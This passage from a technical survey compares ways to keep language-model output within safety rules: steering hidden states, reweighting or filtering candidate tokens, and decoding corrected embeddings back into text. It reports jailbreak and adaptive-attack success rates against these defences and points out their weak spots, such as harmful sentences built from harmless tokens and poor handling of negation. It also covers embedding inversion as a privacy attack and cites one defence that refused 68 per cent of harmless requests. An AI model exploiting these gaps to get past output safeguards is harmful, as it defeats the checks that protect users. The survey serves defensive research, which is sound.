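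A much simpler defence, placing a reminder to behave responsibly around the user's request, cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Llama2 from 72 to 2 per cent, about the same as with BarrierSteer. But with the reminder, the model refused 68 per cent of harmless requests, and its GSM8K score fell from 20.9 to 9.6.

Tran and colleagues' claim that BarrierSteer maintains performance on MMLU and GSM8K holds for Gemma, where scores for following instructions and for conversation also stayed close to the original, but not for Qwen2 1.5B. On Qwen2 1.5B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 24.94 to 12.95 per cent with BarrierSteer and to 12.63 per cent with the polytope, while MMLU was unchanged. GSM8K is the more demanding test for steering because a mathematics problem takes many tokens of working, and a correction can spoil any of them.

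The cause of this drop is unclear. Activation addition and directional ablation produced nearly the same scores, 12.43 and 13.12 per cent, although they change the hidden states in different ways. The score was also the same at α = 0.001 as at α = 0.01. This pattern could come from the shared test set-up rather than the corrections. Until someone finds the cause, the figures do not support the claim that steering preserves this model's mathematical ability.

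### Fourteen barriers at once

Separately trained barriers would let an operator add a rule without changing the existing ones. In the WildGuardMix experiment, merging the 14 barriers with the log-sum-exp formula lowered the share of harmful answers to 0.86 per cent, compared with 1.82 per cent for the full quadratic program.

The settings cast some doubt on this result. Tran and colleagues used κ = 0.01 here, and with 14 barriers the offset (ln K)/κ is about 264, so the formula treats a state that has barely crossed one boundary as if it were hundreds of units outside. With α = 1, the correction must cover that whole distance in one step. The low rate of harmful answers may come more from the size of this correction than from combining the rules well. With κ between 5 and 50, where the offset is nearly zero, 7.6 to 9.0 per cent of answers were harmful.

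Too strong a correction would normally reduce accuracy. On Gemma with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 raised the offset to about 1.4, and MMLU accuracy fell from 71.0 to 44.3 per cent. The WildGuardMix results cover only harmful answers, not refusals or accuracy.

The individual barriers were also less specific than their labels. Each one, used alone, reduced the rate of harmful answers across all 14 categories to between 3.0 and 6.6 per cent, and even the copyright barrier reduced it to 5.7 per cent. This helps general safety, but an operator who wants to forbid one topic and permit another needs a barrier that leaves the permitted topic alone. Correcting for only the two most violated barriers gave a rate of 10.6 per cent, worse than any single barrier.

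### Speed

BarrierSteer's clearest advantage is its cost. These are the times per corrected token on Qwen2 1.5B, on one Nvidia H200 processor.

| Method | Milliseconds per corrected token |
|---|---|
| Safety Polytope, 100 steps | 190.7 |
| Safety Polytope, 1 step | 140.0 |
| BarrierSteer, quadratic program | 33.8 |
| BarrierSteer, two most violated barriers | 29.5 |
| BarrierSteer, merged barrier | 2.4 |

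The polytope's 99 extra steps add about 51 milliseconds, or half a millisecond each. Most of its time is therefore fixed overhead, and a better implementation might remove much of it. The advantage of merging grows with the number of rules. Going from 4 to 60 barriers increased the quadratic program's time from 25 to 275 milliseconds and the merged barrier's time from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds.

The difference is smaller over whole answers, because many tokens need no correction. On one set of harmful requests, the unsteered model took 35.3 seconds in total, BarrierSteer 39.4 and the polytope 102.1. An operator could run BarrierSteer on every conversation for about 12 per cent more time, whereas this implementation of the polytope nearly triples the time.

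## Choosing the next word by where it leads in embedding space

A system can also enforce a rule when the model picks its next token, without steering the hidden states. It takes the most likely candidates, appends each one to the text so far, and computes where each extended text falls in embedding space. It then lowers the probability of candidates that lead into the forbidden region, or rules them out. The output is always a sequence of tokens, so the system never has to decode a vector back into text.

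The correction moves to the space of probabilities, and there it can still be a projection. Let P(t) be the model's probability for token t, and let Z be the total probability of the tokens a rule allows. The usual measure of how far a new distribution Q departs from P is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ Q(t) ln(Q(t)/P(t)). Write P′ for P with the forbidden tokens deleted and the others divided by Z. For any Q that uses only allowed tokens,

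KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, P′) − ln Z.

The first term on the right is zero when Q = P′ and positive otherwise, so P′ is the single nearest permitted distribution. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.3, the size of the correction is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. If their total probability was zero, the projection is undefined.

### SASA: reweighting by distance from a boundary

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, developed SASA, which represents the text by the model's own hidden state for the last token. To draw the boundary, they ran about two million human-rated online comments through the model. They averaged the states of the non-toxic comments (μ₁) and of the toxic ones (μ₂), and computed a matrix Σ that describes how the states vary around those averages. The direction of the boundary and a point on it are

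w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

This is the best possible classifier if both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, and it needs no iterative training. Accuracy levelled off at about 500,000 comments, so that many would have been enough. Any comment with a toxicity rating above zero counted as toxic, so mildly rude comments also influenced where the boundary fell.

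For each candidate t, SASA computes the margin

m(t) = w·(g(x + t) − b)/‖w‖,

where g(x + t) is the hidden state after t has been added to the text x. The margin is the distance to the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side. SASA turns the margins into shares that add up to 1, s(t) = exp(m(t)) / Σ exp(m(u)), with the sum over all candidates u. It then multiplies each probability by exp(βs(t)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant β sets the strength. Ko and colleagues prove that this gives the best trade-off between a high expected share and a low KL divergence from the original probabilities, with the divergence weighted by 1/β.

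Suppose a user asks the household chatbot about the two cleaners, and the reply so far is "You can". The last two columns give the new probabilities.

| Next token | Probability | Margin | Share | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mix | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| poison | 0.10 | −1.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| ask | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

With β = 2, the weight for "ask" is 0.30 × exp(2 × 0.766) = 1.39. Dividing this by the total for all three tokens, 2.35, gives a probability of 0.59. A hard filter at the boundary would remove "mix" and "poison" and leave "ask" with a probability of 1.

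Adding 10 to every margin would put all three candidates deep inside the safe region but leave the new probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between margins affect them. Unlike a projection, SASA therefore keeps reweighting even when every candidate is safe. The reweighting can be drastic, as in one of the paper's examples, where the probability of the word "even" rises from 4 to 99 per cent.

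Ko and colleagues tested SASA on sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater. The table gives the worst of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and the perplexity of the continuations under a larger model. RAD is a 2023 method that uses the same reweighting formula with a separately trained reward model. Both methods use β = 500.

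| Model and prompts | Toxicity: unmodified | RAD | SASA | Perplexity: unmodified | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic prompts | 0.323 | 0.143 | 0.101 | 5.14 | 6.41 | 7.59 |
| Llama 2 7B, challenging prompts | 0.870 | 0.481 | 0.426 | 5.28 | 7.33 | 7.20 |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging prompts | 0.883 | 0.383 | 0.267 | 6.88 | 10.26 | 15.40 |

SASA's text is the least toxic in every row, though on GPT-2 this comes with much higher perplexity. Llama 2 still produced at least one toxic continuation for 45 per cent of the challenging prompts. The method did better on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where the toxicity score fell from 0.727 to 0.234, perhaps because that model's hidden states separate toxic from harmless text more cleanly. Combining SASA with a ban on 403 words lowered Llama 2's score from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

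The rated comments and the Perspective rater both come from Jigsaw, a Google unit, so the boundary may partly reproduce Perspective's criteria for toxicity. That would make SASA's absolute scores look better than they should. It shouldn't affect the comparison with RAD much, since RAD's reward model was trained on the same comments.

### DIESEL: comparing candidates with written descriptions

SASA needs labelled examples for each new rule. DIESEL needs only a description in ordinary words, such as "drug trafficking" or "hate speech". Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2025), in *DIESEL*, embed these descriptions once with a small sentence encoder E of 24 million parameters. At each step the system takes the model's five most probable tokens and gives each one a safety score,

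q(t) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between E(x + t) and any description),

where x is the reply so far, without the user's request. It then picks the token with the highest value of

P(t) + 15·d·q(t),

where d is the gap between the highest and lowest safety scores among the five. If even the best safety score is below 0.6, DIESEL abandons the reply and returns a stock refusal. Each description thus has a forbidden ball around it, containing every text whose cosine similarity to it exceeds 0.4.

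The factor d gives small differences between candidates little effect. With two candidates, the safer one gains 15d² on the other. A gap of d = 0.05 adds about 0.04, which rarely changes the choice, but a gap of 0.25 adds 0.94, which overturns almost any lead in probability. However, one more token moves the embedding of a long reply very little. If the gap shrank from 0.25 to 0.025 in a reply ten times as long, the bonus would fall from 0.94 to 0.009, so the reranking probably has most of its effect in the first few words.

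Ganon and colleagues measured the success rate of four kinds of attack on three chat models. The average rate fell from 41.5 to 12.0 per cent on Llama 3 8B, from 72.5 to 17.8 on Mistral 7B and from 76.0 to 28.3 on Vicuna 7B. Scores on three question-answering tests changed by at most two points, but two of the tests had only 50 questions each, so a single answer changes their scores by two points. Ratings of answer quality on a five-point scale fell by 5 to 8 per cent. The largest single drop was in helpfulness on Vicuna, from 4.01 to 3.42.

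The wording of the descriptions mattered. One adaptive attack succeeded 93 per cent of the time without a defence. Using 14 category titles lowered the rate to 74 per cent, adding full descriptions lowered it to 55 per cent, and splitting those descriptions into 95 short phrases lowered it to 32 per cent. A long description covers many things, so its embedding is probably not very close to a text about any one of them.

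Some successful defences produce strange replies. When asked for instructions for making a bomb, Vicuna with DIESEL began to explain how to build "a time machine using common household items". The reply is fluent and harmless but useless. The model had already generated an offer of detailed instructions for building something before the reranking took effect, so only the object could change. DIESEL also handles negation poorly, a weakness it inherits from its encoder.

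### CBF-LLM: a limit on how fast a score may fall

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, apply the control barrier condition from robotics to the text itself. Their barrier function h(x) is a score for the whole text so far. In the experiments it comes from a sentiment classifier, and equals the score for "positive" minus the higher of the scores for "negative" and "neutral". The rule to enforce is thus that the text should be cheerful, which is easier to test than safety but also less demanding. The filter allows a token t only if

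h(x + t) ≥ (1 − α) h(x).

If the current score is 0.6, the next must be at least 0.42 with α = 0.3 and at least 0.12 with α = 0.8. With α = 1 it only has to be non-negative, which makes the filter an ordinary blocklist. With α = 0 the score can never fall. The program checks tokens from most to least probable, keeps the first 30 that pass, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. If a text starts with a non-negative score, its score can never drop below zero. This guarantee applies to the written text, unlike guarantees about hidden states, but it covers only the score that one classifier gives an unfinished sentence.

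A blocklist lets a text move right up to the boundary, where many continuations would cross it. Slowing the approach should therefore reduce rejections, and the first experiment supports this. Llama 3 8B continued one opening, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but", 100 times. The filter rejected 210 tokens per text when used as a blocklist, 138 with α = 0.8 and 162 with α = 0.3.

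Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) ran a broader test in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, with a less clear-cut result. They used 50 openings from Reddit and had GPT-5-mini rate the continuations from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positivity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| α = 1 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
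| α = 0.8 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| α = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| α = 0.4 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| α = 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| α = 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The blocklist does about as well as any intermediate setting, and the rejection counts follow no clear pattern. One sentence in the paper equates the blocklist with the strictest setting, which makes the intermediate settings look better, but under the paper's own inequality the blocklist is α = 1. Only α = 0 changes the text a lot, and one of its outputs degenerates into hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter".

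### Half a sentence can mislead

In the SASA example, "poison" had the worst margin and its probability fell to almost zero, yet the user needs the answer "You can poison yourself that way". Miyaoka and Inoue give a similar case, "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter would cut off at "clumsy". It is just as easy to let a harmful sentence through. "Take the first bottle and empty it into the" is harmless until the next word is "second". Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that DIESEL cannot remove a token it has already chosen, so harmless choices can combine into a harmful sentence.

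Like most encoders, the scorers in SASA and CBF-LLM were trained on complete texts, and Miyaoka and Inoue say this may make the CBF-LLM scorer less accurate on fragments. *NExT-Guard* (2026) addresses this problem for detection by using a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features inside a model built to evaluate finished texts. It monitors those features as the text streams and needs no token-level labels. Even a perfectly accurate score for a fragment, however, would not show how the sentence will end.

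Looking a few words ahead helps somewhat. In a second version of CBF-LLM, the model proposes several three-token continuations, and the filter tests only the text at the end of each. With two candidates per step, no output was non-positive, compared with 30 per cent for a method that takes the better-scoring of two continuations. But looking three tokens past "You are" is still not far enough to reach the high aspirations.

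The more thorough solution scores a prefix by how it is likely to end. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of a prefix as the probability that the finished text will be safe if the unmodified model completes it. The filter removes every candidate token that would bring V below a threshold c. "You can poison" would have a high V if the model usually continues it as a warning.

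This definition also yields a limit on needless interventions. Let p be the probability that the unmodified model answers a given prompt safely, and consider the answers whose value drops below c at some point. When that first happens, the chance of a safe ending is below c, so for every such answer that ends unsafely, fewer than c/(1 − c) end safely. Unsafe answers make up only 1 − p of the total. The share of safe answers that the filter would disturb is therefore at most

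c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

If the model answers a prompt safely 95 per cent of the time, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 5.3 per cent of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 1.3 per cent. If the model answers safely only 20 per cent of the time (p = 0.2), the formula gives an upper bound of 400 per cent for a threshold of 0.5, which sets no limit because the share of safe answers disturbed can't exceed 100 per cent.

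A real system has to estimate V with a classifier, so the bound no longer holds automatically. Einbinder and colleagues instead calibrate the threshold c on a held-out set of safe answers. They also argue that a hard threshold tolerates errors better than reweighting, because an error matters only if it moves a token's estimated value across c. If a system multiplies probabilities by exp(10V) and its estimates are off by up to 0.1, as much as 46 per cent of the probability can end up on the wrong tokens. The hard threshold loses its advantage when many candidates lie close to c.

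### Dead ends

A filter that deletes tokens can run out of tokens to choose from. This cannot happen if the filter uses the exact value V and the answer starts at or above the threshold c. The value of a prefix is the probability-weighted average of the values after each possible next token, so if that average is at least c, the value after at least one next token must be too. Similarity scores, sentiment scores and imperfect estimates of V lack this averaging property. Even with the exact V, a filter that checks only a few candidates can run out, because the only acceptable token may not be among them.

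CBF-LLM searches further down the list of candidate tokens. At α = 0 it rejected about 350 tokens for every one it wrote. Tokens that far down are improbable, which explains the hashtags. SASA only shifts probability among the likely candidates. One prompt in its tests ended with "automated voices that don't give a", and SASA completed the phrase with a swear word, presumably because almost every likely completion is one. DIESEL's stock refusal is safer, but Ganon and colleagues concede that it sometimes halts replies that still had a safe continuation. Cut-offs stricter than 0.6 also made answers to harmless questions markedly worse.

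Another option is to go back and regenerate part of the text. *RBCBF*, a recent system, treats a violation as the result of risk that has built up over the whole prefix. It returns to the point where the risk became decisive and corrects the next-token probabilities from there, under several rules at once. The paper reports fewer harmful answers than with earlier rollback methods, and fewer repeats of the same violation. In the cleaners example, such a system could delete "Sure, here is how" and restart the reply, which neither steering nor a token filter can do.

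### The cost of scoring every candidate

These systems compute a vector for every candidate token, whereas a steering system tests only one vector per generated token. For a 300-token reply, DIESEL encodes 1,500 slightly different texts and CBF-LLM encodes at least 9,000. Generation slows down less than you might expect from these counts, because the scorers are small or can process candidates together.

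| System | Model | Candidates per token | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | GPT-2 Large | Varies | 38% |
| SASA | Llama 2 7B | Varies | 7% |
| DIESEL | Llama 3 8B | 5 | 34% |
| DIESEL | Vicuna 33B | 5 | 3% |
| CBF-LLM, α from 0.2 to 1 | Llama 3 8B | At least 30 | 18–24% |

The test conditions differ too much to rank the three methods by overhead. DIESEL's relative overhead falls as the language model grows, since its encoder stays the same size. SASA has to run the language model itself on each candidate, so its scoring takes more compute with a larger model, although the measured overhead on Llama 2 was low. CBF-LLM's overhead depends on how often it rejects candidates, and at α = 0 it made generation almost five times slower.

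### Earlier methods that followed gradients

Before these systems, researchers tried to follow the gradient of a classifier instead of testing candidates one by one. PPLM (2020) used the gradient of a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state before each token. Two methods from 2022 went further and revised a whole text at once. COLD, by Qin, Welleck and colleagues, and MuCoLa, by Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, both define an energy that is low when a text is fluent and meets the constraints. They start from a rough draft in continuous form and repeat the step

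y ← y − η∇(energy of y) + random noise.

In COLD, y holds a score for every word in the vocabulary at each position, and a language model helps turn the scores into words at the end. In MuCoLa, y is a sequence of token embeddings, and each step snaps every position to the nearest embedding of a real token. Later words can influence earlier ones, so a bad beginning doesn't rule out a sentence that ends well. Both methods need many passes through the model to produce one short text, and its length has to be fixed in advance.

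Later methods mostly went back to generating text from left to right. BOLT, from 2023, kept the gradients but used them to tune small adjustments to the model's token scores, while RAD and SASA dropped them. Ko and colleagues rank PPLM as the most compute-intensive kind of decoding-time control. In their comparison on GPT-2 Large, PPLM's text had a perplexity of 32.6 and a toxicity of 0.376, compared with 12.1 and 0.083 for SASA. The unmodified model's toxicity was 0.327, so PPLM appears to have made toxicity slightly worse, though its figures come from an earlier paper and Perspective, the tool that rates toxicity, has changed since.

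## Turning a corrected vector back into text

A system that corrects a finished reply has to turn a vector back into text, which steering and token filters don't have to do. Given only the corrected vector P(z), it must find a text x′ whose embedding is close to P(z). Usually no text matches exactly, and there are too many texts to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens.

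Another problem with projection is that it puts the vector on the boundary, an area that training is designed to keep clear of examples. The Safety Polytope's loss, for instance, pushes safe and unsafe examples a margin apart. The better a boundary separates the two groups, the fewer real texts lie near it, so a decoder trained on the embeddings of real texts receives a vector unlike those in its training data. If a system moves the embedding of "Mix these two cleaners" to the boundary between instructions and warnings, the decoder has to produce one or the other, because hardly any sentence is half instruction and half warning. The nearest sentence may be the original.

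### Guess, encode, correct

Most research on turning embeddings back into text is about privacy. Many companies store embeddings of documents in search databases, and a thief who could decode the embeddings could recover the documents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that short texts can be recovered this way. Its method, vec2text, searches for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to a target vector e.

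1. One network writes a first guess from e alone.
2. The encoder computes the guess's embedding, ê.
3. A second network takes in e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

Exact recovery depends heavily on the feedback from the encoder. After 50 rounds, a version with feedback recovered 52.0 per cent of 32-token texts exactly, compared with 4.2 per cent for a version without it. Results improve if the system keeps several candidates in each round and continues from those closest to the target. The table shows results with and without this longer search. BLEU measures the overlap in words and phrases with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

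| Encoder and average length | Search | Exact matches | BLEU | Mean cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | First guess only | 0% | 31.9 | 0.91 |
| GTR, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 92.0% | 97.3 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, 32 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 60.9% | 83.4 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, 81 tokens | 50 rounds, several candidates | 8.0% | 55.0 | 0.99 |

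For enforcement, the last column matters most, because the aim is to reach the permitted point rather than to recover a particular text. By that measure, vec2text does well even on the longer passages. But a text with a cosine of 0.99 to the target can still contain factual errors. In one of the paper's examples, a short biography of a German glass artist, the second guess reached 0.99 but gave the wrong birthday and town.

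The 92 per cent also depends on a long search. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two newer commercial encoders and for GTR, and allowed only five rounds with one candidate each. On texts of 60 to 80 characters, exact matches (ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces) ranged from 6.0 per cent for code snippets with GTR to 47.4 per cent for health-related requests with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. With the OpenAI encoder, the rate was 24.5 per cent for general instructions and 19.8 per cent for paraphrases of them. Each commercial encoder needed its own pair of networks and about 60 hours of training on five processors, so an operator who switches encoders has to retrain the decoder.

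Vec2text recovered almost as many texts after 20 rounds when Morris and colleagues started it from random tokens instead of a sensible guess (50.0 against 51.6 per cent). An enforcement system could therefore start it from the draft that broke the rule, which might preserve wording that the rule does not affect, though Morris and colleagues did not test this.

### Searching with an ordinary language model

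*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, which turns vectors back into text without training a decoder for each encoder. It resembles DIESEL with the goal reversed, since it rewards tokens that bring the text closer to a given vector. A language model starts from the prompt "tell me a story". At each step the search holds 30 partial texts, extends each with the model's 30 most probable next tokens, encodes all 900 results and keeps the 30 closest to the target. The search then runs again with a prompt that asks for a sentence similar to the best result so far.

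On 32-token passages, this search reached mean cosines between 0.90 and 0.97, depending on the encoder. An optional last stage gives the candidate texts to another model, which guesses the original wording. With GTR, this raised token overlap with the original (token F1, out of 100) from 31.8 to 54.4 but lowered the cosine from 0.94 to 0.87, because the model rewrites the text without access to the target vector. The last stage therefore helps an attacker recover the original text, but it makes enforcement worse because the new text's embedding is further from the permitted point.

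Without the last stage, the text can be barely readable, because the search scores only similarity. One email was about printing something and a picture that was making money. From its embedding, the search produced "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!" The full procedure took 90 seconds per passage on one processor, which is much too slow for a chatbot.

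### Longer texts and displaced vectors

Both methods recover less of the detail that carries a text's meaning as the text gets longer, though the loss shows up in different measures. In this table, the vec2text results come from collections outside its training data, and the ZSinvert results come from web passages encoded with Contriever. Where a row gives two lengths, the first is for vec2text.

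| Tokens | vec2text, token F1 | ZSinvert, token F1 | ZSinvert, mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 52.4 | 0.81 |
| 24 / 32 | 92.5 | 50.0 | 0.78 |
| 73 / 64 | 82.6 | 48.0 | 0.74 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 0.73 |

A specially trained decoder loses its advantage by 128 tokens, which is shorter than many chatbot replies. Vec2text's cosine similarity stayed at 0.95 or above on every collection, while ZSinvert's fell steadily as the text got longer.

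All these targets were embeddings of real texts, whereas a corrected vector usually doesn't match any text exactly. The closest available test adds random noise to the target before decoding. The results below are for GTR, whose embeddings have 768 numbers and length 1. Noise of 0.01 in each number has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, close to the 0.31 that adding "not" to an image caption moved its embedding.

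| Noise in each number | Length of the noise | vec2text, share of BLEU kept | ZSinvert, token F1 | ZSinvert, cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | About 90% | 52.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 13% | 53.8 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | No figure | 32.2 | 0.67 |

Morris and colleagues report the 90 per cent figure at a noise level of 0.1, but in their full results search fails completely at that level, so they probably meant 0.001. The networks in vec2text were trained only on exact embeddings and fail on displaced ones. ZSinvert uses the target only to rank candidates, and a slightly displaced target still ranks them sensibly. That makes ZSinvert the better starting point for decoding corrected vectors, even though it is slow and produces poor prose.

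However, noise is an imperfect substitute for projection, because it spreads over all directions, while projection moves the vector in one direction chosen because it changes the meaning. In the noise tests, recovering the original text also counts as success, but a correction should avoid recovering it.

Landau and colleagues also ran noise tests. Their noise scores for ADA, SONAR and T5 measure how well a fitted curve predicts the decline in quality as noise increases, not reconstruction quality itself. A decoder whose text deteriorated quickly but steadily would still score high.

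Their experiment with brain recordings is more informative. The vectors predicted from the recordings decoded to sentences with a BERTScore, which measures similarity by comparing words in context, of 0.830. The same pipeline still scored 0.819 when it received noise instead of brain signals. A BERTScore therefore has to be well above 0.8 to mean much, which makes T5's 0.813 for exact vectors look poor and the 0.87 to 0.98 that Elaasar and Lopes report for prose less impressive. The decoder often wrote a fluent sentence that missed the target, such as "Yes! That's cool" for "That will do", and a reader cannot detect this kind of error from the output alone.

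### How much margin the decoder needs

If the decoder misses its target by a known distance, the system can aim deeper into the safe region. Let p be the target, w a vector of length 1 and w·z ≤ τ the rule. Suppose the embedding of the decoded text always lies within δ of p. If the system chooses p so that w·p ≤ τ − δ, then

w·E(x′) = w·p + w·(E(x′) − p) ≤ (τ − δ) + δ = τ.

The second term is at most δ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because w has length 1. The decoded text therefore satisfies the rule. With several facets, the system lowers every limit by δ. For a rule a·z ≤ b where a does not have length 1, it lowers b by δ‖a‖.

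The published cosines give a rough estimate of δ. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14. The next table applies this conversion to the earlier example, in which z = (0.8, 0.6), w = (1, 0) and τ = 0.5, and the corrected vector must have length 1.

| Decoder | Mean cosine | δ | New limit τ − δ | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
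| vec2text, 32 tokens | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| vec2text, lower limit outside its training data | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| ZSinvert with last stage, GTR, 32 tokens | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| ZSinvert with last stage, Contriever, 128 tokens | 0.73 | 0.74 | −0.24 | 1.10 |

With vec2text on short texts, the margin lengthens the correction by over a third. With ZSinvert on long ones, it almost triples it. (For unit vectors, adding angles instead of distances gives a slightly smaller margin. A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of 8 degrees, so the target can stand at 68 degrees from w, which allows a component of 0.37 instead of 0.36.)

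These values of δ are optimistic. The proof requires a distance that no output exceeds, but the table mostly uses averages. The averages are also imprecise, because a cosine that rounds to 0.99 can correspond to any distance from 0.10 to 0.17. Finally, a projected vector may have no text nearby, so even a perfect search could miss it by more than δ.

Sometimes the margin δ is larger than the distance from the boundary to the safe text. Suppose an instruction and its warning are 0.31 apart, as with the captions, and the boundary runs halfway between them. The warning is then about 0.16 inside the safe region. A δ of 0.14 puts the target just short of the warning. A δ of 0.32 puts it well beyond the warning, where there may be nothing sensible to write.

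Rules can also bound the region from two sides. Suppose the household chatbot must stay on the subject, which requires w·z ≥ 0.3, without coming too close to the forbidden advice, which requires w·z ≤ 0.5. With δ = 0.14, the tightened limits become w·z ≥ 0.44 and w·z ≤ 0.36, and no vector satisfies both. In general, the tightened polytope is empty once δ exceeds the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the original. An encoder that places all texts close together does not help, because it reduces δ and the room inside the polytope by similar amounts.

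The derivation assumes the worst case, in which the whole error points along w. If errors of length 0.14 pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the part along w would typically be only about 0.14/√768 = 0.005, and almost no margin would be needed. Decoding errors are unlikely to be that random, because a decoder tends to produce sentences like those it was trained on. If the nearest such sentence is the one that broke the rule, the error points straight back across the boundary.

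An operator can measure this shift by decoding many corrected vectors, encoding the resulting texts and recording w·(E(x′) − p) each time. A margin that covers 99 per cent of these values should succeed about as often on similar texts, but this is not guaranteed. The system can then test each new reply and, if it fails, try again with a lower limit. A margin that is too small slows the system down because more first attempts fail.

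### Models that write from sentence vectors

Projection fits more naturally into Large Concept Models, because they already produce text by decoding vectors. *The Future of AI* (2025), an overview, describes their three parts: an encoder that turns each sentence into a vector, a core model that predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder that turns the predicted vector into text. The vectors come from SONAR (2023), whose text encoders and decoders are free to use.

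A rule can correct each sentence's vector between the core and the decoder. The core can then use the corrected vector to predict the next sentence. If a correction turns "Mix these two cleaners" into a warning, the model might also omit "Then wait ten minutes." Since one SONAR vector can be decoded into many languages, one boundary might work for all of them, provided the encoder places translations close together.

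The Large Concept Model's core learns to predict the next sentence's vector with either a squared-error loss or a diffusion method, which starts from noise and refines it step by step. Suppose "Mix them" and "Never mix them" are equally likely to come next. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the midpoint of their vectors, which isn't the embedding of either sentence and may lie at the boundary. A diffusion model can pick one of the two instead, but it needs many steps.

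*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sentence vectors but changes the training. The model predicts a vector, the fixed SONAR decoder turns it into probabilities for each word, and the loss depends on the probability of the correct words. Training therefore penalises a vector for decoding badly rather than for its distance from the correct vector. The same loss could train a correction step to prefer points that the decoder handles well. The paper reports competitive text quality for models with between 39 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

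SONAR's decoder was not specifically trained to handle displaced vectors. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025), which uses SONAR to encode sentences and decode the simplified versions, reports that SONAR's training combined translation, the repair of corrupted sentences and a squared-error term. Learning to repair corrupted sentences makes the system tolerant of damaged text, but decoding a vector that has been moved is a different task. SONAR's near-perfect score on exact vectors therefore does not give the δ for projected ones.

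### Projection while a text takes shape

Text diffusion models turn a vector into text gradually instead of in one large jump. They start with a sequence of masked or random tokens and refine all positions over many denoising steps. At each step, the model has a table of probabilities with a row for each position and a column for each possible token. A system can correct this table before the next step, while the whole text can still change, so a warning at the end can influence the beginning, as in COLD.

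*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) introduces a projection at this point: it looks for a table close to the model's own whose text satisfies the rule. Two obstacles prevent a direct calculation. Picking the most probable token at each position is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax, which mixes tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The rule is also usually non-linear, so the method turns it into a penalty. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a penalty of the same type. For one rule, it takes small steps downhill on

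KL(y, x̂) + λ·Δg(y) + (μ/2)·Δg(y)²,

where x̂ is the model's table, y is the corrected one and Δg(y) is the amount by which y breaks the rule. If the violation does not shrink enough, the method multiplies μ by a constant, which makes the next attempt stricter. A further term discourages changes outside a chosen set of positions, so that the correction leaves the rest of the program alone.

A mixture can satisfy a rule that the final text breaks. Suppose a table gives "mix" a probability of 0.55 and "avoid" 0.45, and the corresponding texts have harm scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The average score is 0.54, which meets a limit of 0.6. But the final text uses the most probable word, "mix", and scores 0.9. When the method for code adjusts the penalty, it therefore fills in the most probable tokens and measures the violation on the resulting program. It also skips the correction if that program already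 passes.

For toxicity, the term Δg would normally come from a trained classifier that stands in for human judgement, so the projection enforces the classifier's score, including its mistakes. To use an embedding region instead, one could set g to w·E(x), but the encoder would then have to accept mixtures of tokens, which it was not trained on.

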